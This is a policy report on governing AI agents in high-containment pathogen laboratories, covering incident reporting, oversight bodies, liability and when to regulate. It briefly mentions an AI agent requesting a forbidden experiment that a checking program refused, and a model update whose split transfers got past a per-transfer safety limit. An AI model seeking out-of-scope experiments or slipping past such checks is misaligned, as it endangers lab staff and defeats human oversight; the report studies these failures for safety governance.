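In 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program recorded 215 reported releases and one worker who fell ill. The number of reported releases then rose by 27%. The number of registered institutions grew by only four, to 230, which is too few to explain the rise. The laboratories may have had more accidents, done more work or become more willing to report. The counts cannot separate these explanations because the programme does not publish the number of procedures.

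Many reportable events are small. Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* describes a worker in a Texas BSL-3 laboratory who pricked themselves with a clean needle while preparing to draw blood from a rabbit infected with anthrax. An official called the risk of infection "extremely tiny", and the worker chose to take antibiotics. Reports like this are useful because they show where the next serious accident might come from.

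NIH's draft biosafety policy would extend reporting beyond select agents. Institutions would have to tell NIH within 24 hours about any known or possible laboratory infection, any escape that could endanger the community, and several kinds of incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. These include possible releases caused by equipment failure, even when the backup systems worked. Institutions would send a full report within 30 days and later publish it with any permitted redactions. NIH would publish a yearly summary.

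If the vaccine agent damaged a robot and the virus leaked from the enclosure but stayed safely contained in the room, the laboratory would probably have to report it. It probably would not have to report a request by the agent for a forbidden experiment that the checking program refused, although other users of the same agent would want to know.

For near misses like this, the draft proposes a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. Institutions could send it voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, secondary failures and problems with procedures. The independent centre would remove details that identify people or institutions and look for patterns. NIH could not use the reports for enforcement or funding decisions, provided the incident caused no infection or release into the environment.

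### Why pilots report their own mistakes

US aviation has used a similar bargain for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

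The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. A year later it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident, or the pilot has another recent violation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now file tens of thousands of reports a year.

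Protection from punishment matters because the only witness to a near miss is often the person who made the mistake. Without protection, she risks her job by reporting it, mostly for the benefit of strangers. Under the FAA's rules, reporting is in her own interest too, because it protects her if someone else noticed the mistake. But this gives people more reason to report mistakes that others might discover, so the reports cannot be used to measure how common each kind of mistake is.

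The NIH proposal copies the independent collector and the removal of names, but its protection is weaker in three ways. The institution files the report, so a technician must first admit her mistake to an employer who could discipline her. The promise covers only NIH, so another regulator could still act. The protection also depends on whether she is infected, which she cannot know right after a possible exposure. NIH could fix the first problem by letting individuals report directly to the centre and forbidding retaliation against them.

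Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation. Only eight institutions on the select agent register had approval for BSL-4 work in 2024, so an expert might identify the institution from a few details of an incident. The centre may have to hold back some reports until it can combine them with others.

Higher costs can discourage reporting as effectively as punishment. GovAI wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider biosafety standards, which would give laboratories a financial reason to follow them. But if an insurer raised a laboratory's premium after every near miss it reported, the laboratory would report fewer. The insurer would do better to ask whether the laboratory tests its interlocks and has a working system for reporting near misses, and to charge more if it does not.

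### What an AI-related report should contain

GovAI proposes a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, with a shared way of classifying them. It would build on existing systems such as the select agent programme, but include more laboratories and cover work that uses AI. A central registry is particularly useful for AI because many laboratories may use the same model. An update that makes an agent misread units in one laboratory may cause the same error in all of them on the same day.

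None of the details that the select agent rules require for a theft or loss concerns software. An AI-related report would need at least these fields:

1. What happened, and whether it caused an infection, an exposure, a release, damage or no harm.
2. The AI system's name, supplier and version, and the date of its last update.
3. What the system was allowed to do, and which equipment, accounts and programs it could reach.
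4. What the system proposed or did, what a person approved, and what the equipment then did.
5. Which controls should have caught the problem, which one did, and how long that took.
6. The containment level and the general risk group of the material, without the strain, the genetic sequence or the steps of the experiment.
7. How many samples the problem affected, and how many procedures the system carried out in the same period.
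8. What the laboratory changed afterwards, and whether other users of the system may have the same problem.

The seventh field would supply the rate that existing accident records lack. The fifth field would show which controls work in practice. If human approval almost always misses the problems that other controls catch later, laboratories should stop relying on it.

AI companies would also need to take part, since a company may hear about a fault from one customer before it affects another. They currently have little obligation to do so. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring developers of the most advanced AI to report incidents. A laboratory could partly make up for this with a contract that requires its supplier to tell it promptly about faults found elsewhere.

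The registry would attract intruders, because a list of failed controls shows where laboratories are weak. Its operators should send urgent warnings directly to laboratories that use the affected system, and delay publication until those laboratories have had time to fix the fault.

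## Which institutions should be responsible

Several public bodies already influence how high-containment laboratories use AI, but each oversees only part of that use. A laboratory regulator inspects airlocks and inventories, a funding agency reviews the research plan, and an AI institute, where one exists, tests the model. In the United States, no single body is required to examine an AI agent, the robots it directs and the virus it works with as one system.

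### Who holds power in the United States

The institution that runs the laboratory has the most direct control. It employs the staff, owns the robots, appoints the biosafety committee and can stop an experiment within minutes. But it also receives the grants for its projects, so it should not be their only judge.

Funding agencies can refuse a project, attach conditions to a grant or take the money back. Under the July policy, they also set up the independent review body and make the final decision after receiving its advice. An agency that wants a project to succeed therefore helps decide whether the project is too dangerous.

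The select agent programme, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, has the strongest legal position. The Congressional Research Service found that no other federal biosafety or biosecurity law carried enforceable penalties for laboratories in general. Nobody may hold a select agent without registering with the programme, which reviews each laboratory's safety, security and emergency plans. Certain restricted experiments also need federal review, and the health department's inspector general can fine people and institutions that break the rules. However, the programme's list had only 68 agents and toxins in August 2024, and an AI-designed virus might not match any of them.

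The White House science office has a much weaker role. The US Government policy gives the office's planned group on AI and biology no power to approve or stop anything and sets no date for its first meeting, although Nextgov describes the group as a new oversight body.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad powers to regulate AI. NIST's testers could find that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, but they could not order the developer to fix it.

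Congress may add the federal cybersecurity agency as another overseer. Two proposals from September 2026 would give it duties to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. This could help laboratories resist intruders, but it could also make oversight harder to coordinate. *A Project-Management Governance Model for Strengthening Biosafety Oversight* (Enabulele, Saah and colleagues, 2025) warns that agencies with overlapping roles and different deadlines may duplicate audits and leave it unclear who is accountable. Its evidence is thin, since it illustrates the problem with a hypothetical laboratory and does not measure the effects.

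### Laboratories without federal money

Evidence of gaps in US oversight is stronger than evidence of harm from overlap. A company with even one small federal life-sciences grant must check all its life-sciences research against the July policy's definitions. A company with no such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although not doing so may count against it if it later seeks federal money.

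Even at a university that receives federal funds, the ban covers only research that the government pays for. The university must report other dangerous projects each year, but the policy does not require it to stop them. The US Government acknowledges that ending such research everywhere would take a new statute, and has asked a working group to explore the options.

Nobody knows how much research falls into this gap. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. Much of that private research may be low-risk, and some companies are covered by existing rules because they work under federal contracts or hold select agents.

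Wider rules would also need someone to find the laboratories that ignore them. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes a congressional committee's report on a laboratory in California that held infectious agents and mice without the required licences or biosafety oversight.

Regulating suppliers is one way to reach laboratories that never apply for a grant. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from January 2026 that would make companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers, whether or not the buyer had federal funding. The bill would also require a review of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to close the gaps. Screening cannot show how a laboratory uses what it buys, but unusual orders could help inspectors decide where to look.

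### Britain, the European Union and China

British law regulates laboratories as workplaces, so it applies whoever funds the research. Employers must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, before they first use a biological agent that causes human disease. Its inspectors can enter a laboratory and order dangerous work to stop. A separate 2001 law lets the police check security at sites that hold listed pathogens. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has relevant technical skills but no statutory power over developers or laboratories. The Health and Safety Executive could stop an experiment run by an unsafe AI agent, but it might need the institute's help to recognise the danger.

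The European Union also protects laboratory staff through employment law. Its directive on biological agents at work, adopted in 2000, requires employers to assess risks, use suitable containment and notify national authorities before first using the more hazardous agents. It covers public and private employers, but enforcement depends on each member state.

The EU's AI Act only partly covers AI in these laboratories, because it excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If a university built its own AI agent for vaccine research and used it only for that, the Act would not apply to the agent. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 does not become exempt when a scientist uses it, because its developer made it for many purposes. The developer still has duties under the Act, including assessing severe risks if the model is among the most capable.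 Those duties apply to the model, and fulfilling them does not count as approval for a particular experiment.

Lawmakers included the exclusion to protect scientific freedom, and it spares thousands of harmless research projects from product regulation. But it applies based on an AI system's purpose, regardless of how hazardous the material the system handles is. Masisi and colleagues recommend treating AI for biological design as high-risk under the Act, with risk assessment before use, records of its outputs and independent oversight for sensitive applications. Lawmakers would have to narrow the exclusion before these requirements could cover tools built only for research. A simpler change would be to add AI agents to the risk assessment that the workplace directive already requires, since the directive applies to the laboratory in any case.

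China gives government departments more direct control over experiments. High-containment laboratories need approval from provincial or national health or agriculture authorities for experiments with highly pathogenic microbes, under a regulation on pathogen laboratories first issued in 2004 and the Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021. China's 2026 measures on AI ethics add a separate review of AI research, largely through committees at the institutions doing the work. A project like the vaccine agent could therefore face one review of the pathogen and another of the AI, but neither group of reviewers would necessarily consider how the two interact.

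### What African committees have to ask

Masisi and colleagues reviewed the laws and policies of several African countries. None of the biosafety committees and authorities they examined, including those in South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia, was explicitly required by its mandate to assess AI models used in research. No legal instrument they reviewed required scientists to disclose that AI had helped design an organism or plan an experiment. The researchers attribute these gaps to the age of the rules, most of which predate the use of AI in biology. The review relied on published documents, so some committees may ask about AI even though no rule requires it.

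A committee can add a question about AI to its application form, but the division of responsibility between ministries is harder to fix. In many of these countries, biosafety belongs to an environment ministry, biosecurity to defence, computer security to communications, and AI to an innovation department. An intruder who alters an automated laboratory's settings causes both a computer breach and a biosafety incident. If staff report it only as a breach, the people who understand the pathogen may learn of it late. The laboratory should be able to send one report that reaches both the biosafety and computer security authorities.

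A single project may also span several countries. Masisi and colleagues describe research in which scientists design an organism in one country, order the DNA from another and test the result in a third. The country where the testing takes place has the clearest claim to supervise the physical risk, but its regulator may have no power to demand records from the AI company or the DNA supplier.

### What international bodies can see

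The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes laboratory guidance and helps countries follow it, but it cannot license laboratories or order them to close. By special agreement, it inspects the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the remaining official stocks of smallpox virus. In 2024 WHO's member states adopted a resolution on managing laboratory risks. SIPRI finds that countries still have few practical ways to turn such commitments into coordinated action.

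The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying that members comply. Instead, governments exchange annual reports that include the names, locations and general activities of their high-containment laboratories. According to SIPRI, about 40% of the treaty's nearly 190 members, or about 75 governments, file nothing in any given year. Those that do report vary greatly in how much they disclose, and some keep their reports from the public.

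Many members have no BSL-4 laboratory, and some have few officials to fill in the forms, so a missing report does not mean that a government is hiding a weapons programme. Missing reports from countries with many such laboratories would be more worrying, but SIPRI does not break down the figure in this way. Even a complete set of reports would contain little about AI, because governments designed the forms before laboratories used it. SIPRI suggests that members consider voluntary templates for newer activities such as making synthetic DNA. These templates could include a question about AI agents that direct work with pathogens.

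International oversight depends on national rules, but most countries with BSL-3 laboratories have published no national guidance on dual-use research. A new treaty body for AI in laboratories would have little information to act on until more governments knew what their own laboratories were doing.

### Four designs for an overseer

A country that wants one body to lead could expand its laboratory regulator's remit to cover AI, create an independent board or agency, give the job to an AI regulator, or rely on accredited private certifiers. The table compares how these four options would work in the United States.

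| Design | Legal power | Expertise | Independence from funders | Reach over private laboratories | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the select agent programme | Strong, but only for listed agents | Containment and security | Partial, because its parent departments also fund research | Those with select agents | Quick for guidance, slow for wider powers |
| Independent board, as in the current bill | Control over federal funding | Life sciences, security and biosafety | Strong | None | Slow, because it needs a new law |
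| AI regulator | None at present | AI models | Strong | Indirect, through AI developers | Slow to set up, then quick to act on a faulty model |
| Private certifiers | None unless a law or contract requires the certificate | Whatever they can hire | Strong, but laboratories usually pay them | Any laboratory that needs a certificate | Quick to start |

**Extending the laboratory regulator's remit to AI** would build on an existing register, trained inspectors and penalties. In Britain, a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers both public and private laboratories. Nigeria offers a precedent for widening a remit, as Masisi and colleagues report that in 2019 it gave its biosafety agency authority over gene editing and synthetic biology.

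In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the US select agent programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees. The CDC runs high-containment laboratories itself, and the health department that houses it also contains NIH. Extra staff would not solve this problem. The programme's inspectors would also need to learn how to examine an AI agent's permissions and logs. They could get that expertise from NIST, which could not easily acquire their experience of containment.

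**An independent board** would separate decisions about danger from decisions about funding. Congress had a similar aim in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with nine members: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could serve. A president who removed a member would have to give Congress the reasons within ten days.

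Under the bill, a member's current or past participation in high-risk research would count as a potential conflict of interest and could lead to removal. This would stop scientists from approving work that benefits them, but it could also exclude those who best understand the experiments. The bill reserves no seat for an AI specialist.

A bigger objection is that the board would review only federal funding, so it would not narrow the gap in oversight of privately funded research. Creating the board is also taking a long time. A Senate committee held a hearing on an earlier version of the bill in July 2024 and approved the current version 11 to 2 a year later, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The last action listed on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar in September 2025. If Congress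 does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

An agency with power over every laboratory would be more useful than a board that controls grants. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 proposal by Ryan Ritterson and colleagues to create a national agency for biorisk management. Such an agency could license and inspect laboratories and investigate accidents without depending on research funders. Supporters of the existing system worry that new requirements would raise costs and push research into countries with looser rules. That is a serious concern for ordinary biology, so the agency's strictest powers should apply only to the most dangerous work.

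**An AI regulator** could deal with a faulty model once, on behalf of every laboratory that uses it. If each of the 230 institutions on the select agent register spent 40 hours testing the same update, the total would be 9,200 hours, and many would lack the skills to do it well. The European Commission can already demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, in serious cases, order them to withdraw a model. Some developers would accept a US equivalent. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which developers of the most advanced models would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Anthropic may benefit from rules it is already equipped to meet, but its support weakens the claim that such oversight would be unworkable.

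An AI regulator that tests only models would miss faults that appear when a model is connected to equipment. For example, testing GPT-5 alone might never have revealed the buffer error at Ginkgo. Many specialist design tools also come from academic groups that let anyone download them, so there may be no company to supervise and no way to recall the copies. An AI regulator should therefore advise on laboratory safety but not lead it.

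**Private certifiers** could start work soonest. They can hire biologists and software engineers without waiting for new civil service posts, and one certifier can work in several countries. Governments can also make certification compulsory. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, and NIST will write the standards and tests. A similar rule could require high-containment laboratories to use only certified AI agents.

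Certification has spread more slowly where it is not required. The international standard for managing biological risk, ISO 35001, already covers policies, responsibilities and performance checks. SIPRI reports that the standard's voluntary status, the cost of certification and poor alignment with national rules have limited its use.

Certifiers also have a reason to please the laboratories that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often falsely reported that pollution was just within the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the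 factories polluted less. A laboratory regulator should adopt the same arrangement before it relies on private certifiers.

For the United States, the most practical choice is to extend the select agent programme, have NIST's AI centre advise it, and ask Congress to widen its reach to dangerous work that involves no listed agent. An independent agency would be better in the long run because it would remove the conflict of interest. But the current bill is moving slowly, so laboratories will probably be using AI agents for years before such an agency exists. Until then, USDA staff can inspect the CDC's laboratories, and GAO can audit the whole programme.

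### Dividing the duties

No lead body can do everything itself. Each duty needs one lead that must carry it out and a separate body that checks for failures. The next table shows these roles for a US laboratory such as the one running the vaccine project.

| Duty | Lead | Check | What is missing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool testing | AI developer, for every version it releases | NIST's AI centre tests selected versions, and the laboratory tests its own set-up with harmless material | A legal duty on developers to submit models for testing |
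| Project approval | The institution's biosafety committee | The independent review body for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and the select agent regulators for restricted experiments | Outside review of most privately funded work |
| Daily control | Lead scientist | Biosafety officer, who does not report to her | A requirement to record changes to the AI system |
| Inspection | Select agent regulators | GAO audits of the programme | Federal inspectors for laboratories without select agents |
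| Incident analysis | The national centre that NIH has proposed | Select agent regulators, using the reports that laboratories must send them | The centre itself |
| Power to halt | Biosafety officer, though any worker may stop an experiment in an emergency | Select agent regulators, who can suspend a laboratory's registration | A similar federal power over laboratories without select agents |

The lead scientist controls the daily work but does not have the final say on whether it continues. The developer leads testing because it is the only party certain to have every version. It also has an interest in a good result, so the two checks on its work are particularly important.

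### Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose the developer updates the model behind the vaccine agent overnight. The old version added each liquid in a single transfer, while the new one splits it into several small transfers. The checking program limits the size of each transfer but not the total, so it approves the plan. The robot overfills a plate, and it spills inside the sealed enclosure. A technician opens the enclosure to clean up and tears her glove.

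The biosafety officer halts the work and arranges medical care for the technician. The institution reports the exposure to the select agent regulators at once. The AI agent's log records the version change, and engineers find the missing limit.

The institution should be the first to answer to the regulators and the technician, because it chose to connect the model to the robot and only it could test the two together with its checking program. Within the institution, the lead scientist must explain why a new version ran without a trial, and the staff who maintain the program must explain why it ignored the total volume. The committee shares the blame if it approved the project without asking who could change the model. The technician may have opened the enclosure too soon, but if nobody had trained her to handle a spill inside it, her supervisors are more at fault than she is.

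The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what it knew and what it told its customers. If it changed the model without notice, or gave the laboratory no way to keep the old version, it denied the laboratory the chance to catch the problem. It bears more of the blame if another customer had already reported the same fault. If it announced the change and advised customers to test it, and the laboratory installed it anyway, most of the responsibility returns to the laboratory.

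US law does not follow this division very closely. The select agent regulators could penalise the institution, but they would have little authority over a developer that never possessed the virus. The institution might try to recover its losses from the developer, although software contracts often limit the supplier's liability. In the EU, the technician may have a more direct route to compensation. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence.

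Until US law changes, an institution has to set the developer's duties by contract. The contract should be in place before the agent works with a pathogen. It should require the developer to give advance notice of updates, let the institution keep a tested version, warn it promptly about faults found elsewhere, and give it access to the developer's records after an accident. It should also state what the developer will pay if it breaks these terms. If the developer refuses, the laboratory can run a model on its own computers instead, so that nobody outside can change it without warning.

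## The case for regulating early and the case for waiting

Governments that want rules for AI in high-containment laboratories also have to decide when to adopt them. A rule is early if it takes effect before a technology is widely used and before it has done serious harm, and late if it takes effect after either. AI that monitors laboratory equipment is already common, so a rule on monitoring would probably be late. A rule on AI agents that choose experiments with dangerous pathogens could still be early, because the documented experience with agents that choose experiments comes from ordinary biotechnology.

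The main argument for regulating early is that a technology becomes harder to change once people depend on it. The main argument for waiting is that regulators will know more later, so they are less likely to ban something useful or overlook the real danger. Which argument is stronger depends largely on which mistakes people can undo, and on whether an early rule would stop them from learning about the danger.

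### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the harms are hard to foresee early on because a young technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only after people use it on a large scale.

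Technologies become harder to regulate later because of entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and interests around them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A BSL-4 laboratory has much in common with these, but an AI agent does not, since staff can disconnect it in minutes. However, if a laboratory designs its rooms around robots and its staff lose their bench skills, disconnecting the agent could mean stopping the research.

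Collingridge believed that people will always make mistakes and that better forecasting would not solve the problem, so they should prefer decisions they can correct. A correctable decision has a low "control cost", his term for the cost of correcting a mistake. It is also insensitive to error, which means people discover and fix a mistake quickly and lose little in the meantime. He therefore favoured small units, low fixed costs and several competing options, even if this meant losing some economies of scale. A laboratory could follow this advice by keeping a tested older version of its AI model and making sure staff can still do the experiments by hand.

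Genus and Stirling value this approach but find gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the groups affected by a technology to share power over it, each with a veto. He did not explain how to identify those groups in advance, or how they could prevail against powerful companies and agencies. The approach would be very hard to apply to research on potential pandemic viruses. That research could affect almost everyone, and little of it would go ahead if every affected group had a veto.

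Another main objection to gradual change is that it may be too slow for urgent problems such as climate change. Pathogens create a different difficulty, because some mistakes cannot be corrected, such as releasing a virus that then spreads between people. Collingridge's answer was to avoid decisions that society cannot take in small steps. That supports a ban on the most dangerous experiments, but it is less helpful for vaccine work, where refusing to act can also cause deaths.

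### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists had already studied irreversible choices. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered whether to develop wild land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible choice, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

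Suppose a road is worth 10, and the forest in its path is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. A planner who builds now gains 10 and destroys a forest worth 8 on average, so her expected net gain is 2. If she waits a year, she loses 1 to the delay but learns the forest's value, and can build only if it is worthless. She then has a 50% chance of gaining 10, so her expected net gain is 4 after subtracting the loss from the delay. Waiting is better, although a calculation based only on the forest's average value would favour building now.

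Later economists doubted that this result would hold in more complicated cases, such as when the planner can choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than generally recognised, but it can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

Supporters of early rules can point out that an escaped virus or a published dangerous method cannot be taken back, but opponents can reply that a rule may also do lasting damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries have an obligation to regulate AI. It also reports the view of critics who would postpone rules on distant threats until "a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge".

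Repealing a rule does not undo all its effects. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that firms can rarely recover most of what they invest. If a rule makes a laboratory rebuild its ventilation, repeal will not return the money. Scientists who leave a field because of a ban may never come back. Rules can also become hard to repeal, since inspectors, consultants and companies that already comply may want to keep them. But if a rule changes every year, companies may put off building safer laboratories until they know what the next version will require.

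A government can make some preparations without choosing between regulating early and waiting. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build their capacity to govern AI now, before they know which rules they will need. Their argument assumes that AI could transform society, but the case for training laboratory inspectors to examine AI agents does not depend on that. If the agents turn out to be dangerous, a government with trained inspectors can act sooner, and if they turn out to be harmless, it has wasted only some training.

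### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might prove dangerous. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage, and some industries cannot switch back.

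In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes. If nothing goes wrong, they become more confident that nothing will. Let *p* be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous and *λ* the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability of danger is:

*p*e^(−*λt*) / (*p*e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *p*)

Acemoglu and Lensman use a 20% initial probability that the danger is real and a rate of 0.05 per year, so a real danger would take 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

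They find that adoption should start slowly, in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and usually speed up later. In their numerical example, a disaster costs one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster improvement justifies more caution here because it increases the possible damage and a short delay matters less when the later benefits are large. The result reverses when the damage is small compared with the benefits.

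In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the harm each industry would impose on others could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge to set it. A simpler policy lets low-risk industries adopt freely and makes high-risk ones wait. The equivalent for laboratories would be to allow AI agents in ordinary biotechnology now and keep them out of high containment until there is more evidence.

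The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values of the quantities in their model. Their assumption about learning is more questionable, because in the model people learn about the danger simply as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that people may have to use AI before they can discover its harms. In his two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes a real danger more likely to come to light. If people can later stop using a technology, it may be worth trying even when they expect it to do net harm at first.

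For example, suppose AI brings benefits of 1 in each period but has a 30% chance of causing harm of 4. Its expected value in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. Full adoption reveals whether it is dangerous, so people keep using it only in the 70% of cases where it is safe. If benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first, they add 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The total is 0.43, so trying the technology is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

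The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption in Gans's model, compared with a world where learning is impossible. An optimist expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may adopt more |
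| By testing or waiting | No change | Optimists may slow down, and pessimists do not change |

High-containment laboratories need to learn from both trials and normal use. A trial with harmless material could expose an error like GPT-5's altered buffer volume at Ginkgo without putting anyone at risk, but it would be less likely to show how staff behave after relying on an agent for two years. Gans warns that tests outside normal use are less reliable when the effects of AI depend on human behaviour.

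Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends running small experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing development. That is sensible for AI agents that work with fertiliser microbes. With a potential pandemic virus, even a small experiment could start an outbreak, so the case for learning through use is much weaker.

### Speed limits and the use of extra time

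*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company can expand a technology or hold it steady, but not shrink it. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if the technology succeeds or lose less if it fails. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

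Koh and Sanguanmoo study a cap on how far a technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may still expand more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps to see whether bad news arrives. They prove that this extra caution never makes society worse off than if the regulator had controlled the expansion directly. They also show that, among the policies with the best worst-case result, an adjustable cap is the only one the regulator will not later have reason to replace.

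A regulator could cap the number of high-containment laboratories where AI agents may choose experiments. It could allow three in the first year and raise the number after reviewing those laboratories' records. It would first need to know which laboratories use AI agents, and the US reporting rules for select agents (regulated pathogens and toxins) do not require laboratories to report their software.

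Slower adoption also gives people time to make a technology safer, although they may not use that time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a scenario in which the regulator of a company developing advanced AI promises to limit both the monthly chance of catastrophe and how long the rules can delay development. Safety research must halve the danger almost six times before the final model meets the risk limit. This would take at least 17.2 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety.

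The deadline allows 30 months for all development. The regulator could keep both promises if safety research were somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but not if it fell below 57% of the assumed rate (17.2 divided by 30). Nobody has measured how productive such research is, and the scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also notes that existing AI systems remain dangerous during a pause, so a delay without useful safety research can add to the total risk.

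The same problem could arise in laboratories. If a government bans AI agents from high containment for two years and nobody tests them in that time, it will know little more when the ban ends. Such a ban is much easier to defend if the government also pays for trials with harmless material.

### A two-period example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can combine these arguments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some use of AI is dangerous. If it is, it causes harm of 40 (in, say, millions of dollars) in each period without a rule. A rule costs 5 in each period and prevents all the harm. After the first period, everyone learns whether the use is dangerous.

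| Policy | First period | Second period | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and adopt a rule only if the use is dangerous | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Adopt a rule now, and repeal it if the use is safe | 5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Adopt a rule now that nobody can repeal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Waiting is the best choice here because the expected harm in the first period is 4, while the rule costs 5. The second period is the same under waiting and the repealable early rule, since the government then knows whether the danger is real and can act accordingly. The repealable early rule becomes the better choice if the chance of danger is above 12.5%, which is the rule's cost of 5 divided by the 40 in first-period harm if the danger is real.

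Now suppose the technology might become entrenched. If the government waits, there is a 50% chance that it can no longer control a dangerous use in the second period. The expected cost of waiting becomes:

4 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5) = 4 + 2.25 = 6.25

The repealable early rule still results in a loss of 5.5, so it is now the better choice. It is better whenever the chance of losing control is above about 29%.

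Finally, suppose the early rule also prevents learning, perhaps because it bans the trials that would have shown whether the danger is real. In the second period, the government still believes the chance of danger is 10%. Keeping the rule would cost another 5, while dropping it would risk an expected harm of 4, so the government drops it. The early rule then has a total expected cost of 5 + 4 = 9, and waiting is better again at 6.25.

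An early rule that allows some supervised trials would fall between these cases. If the trials have a chance *r* of revealing the truth, the early rule has an expected loss of 9 − 3.5*r*, which is better than waiting only if *r* is above about 79%. A government that acts early should therefore protect the research that could show whether the rule is needed.

The regulator should also make sure it can repeal the rule. Suppose again that everyone learns the truth, but an unnecessary rule might stay in force anyway. If the chance of that is above one in six, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting early, even with a 50% chance of losing control. An expiry date could make the rule less likely to stay in force by default.

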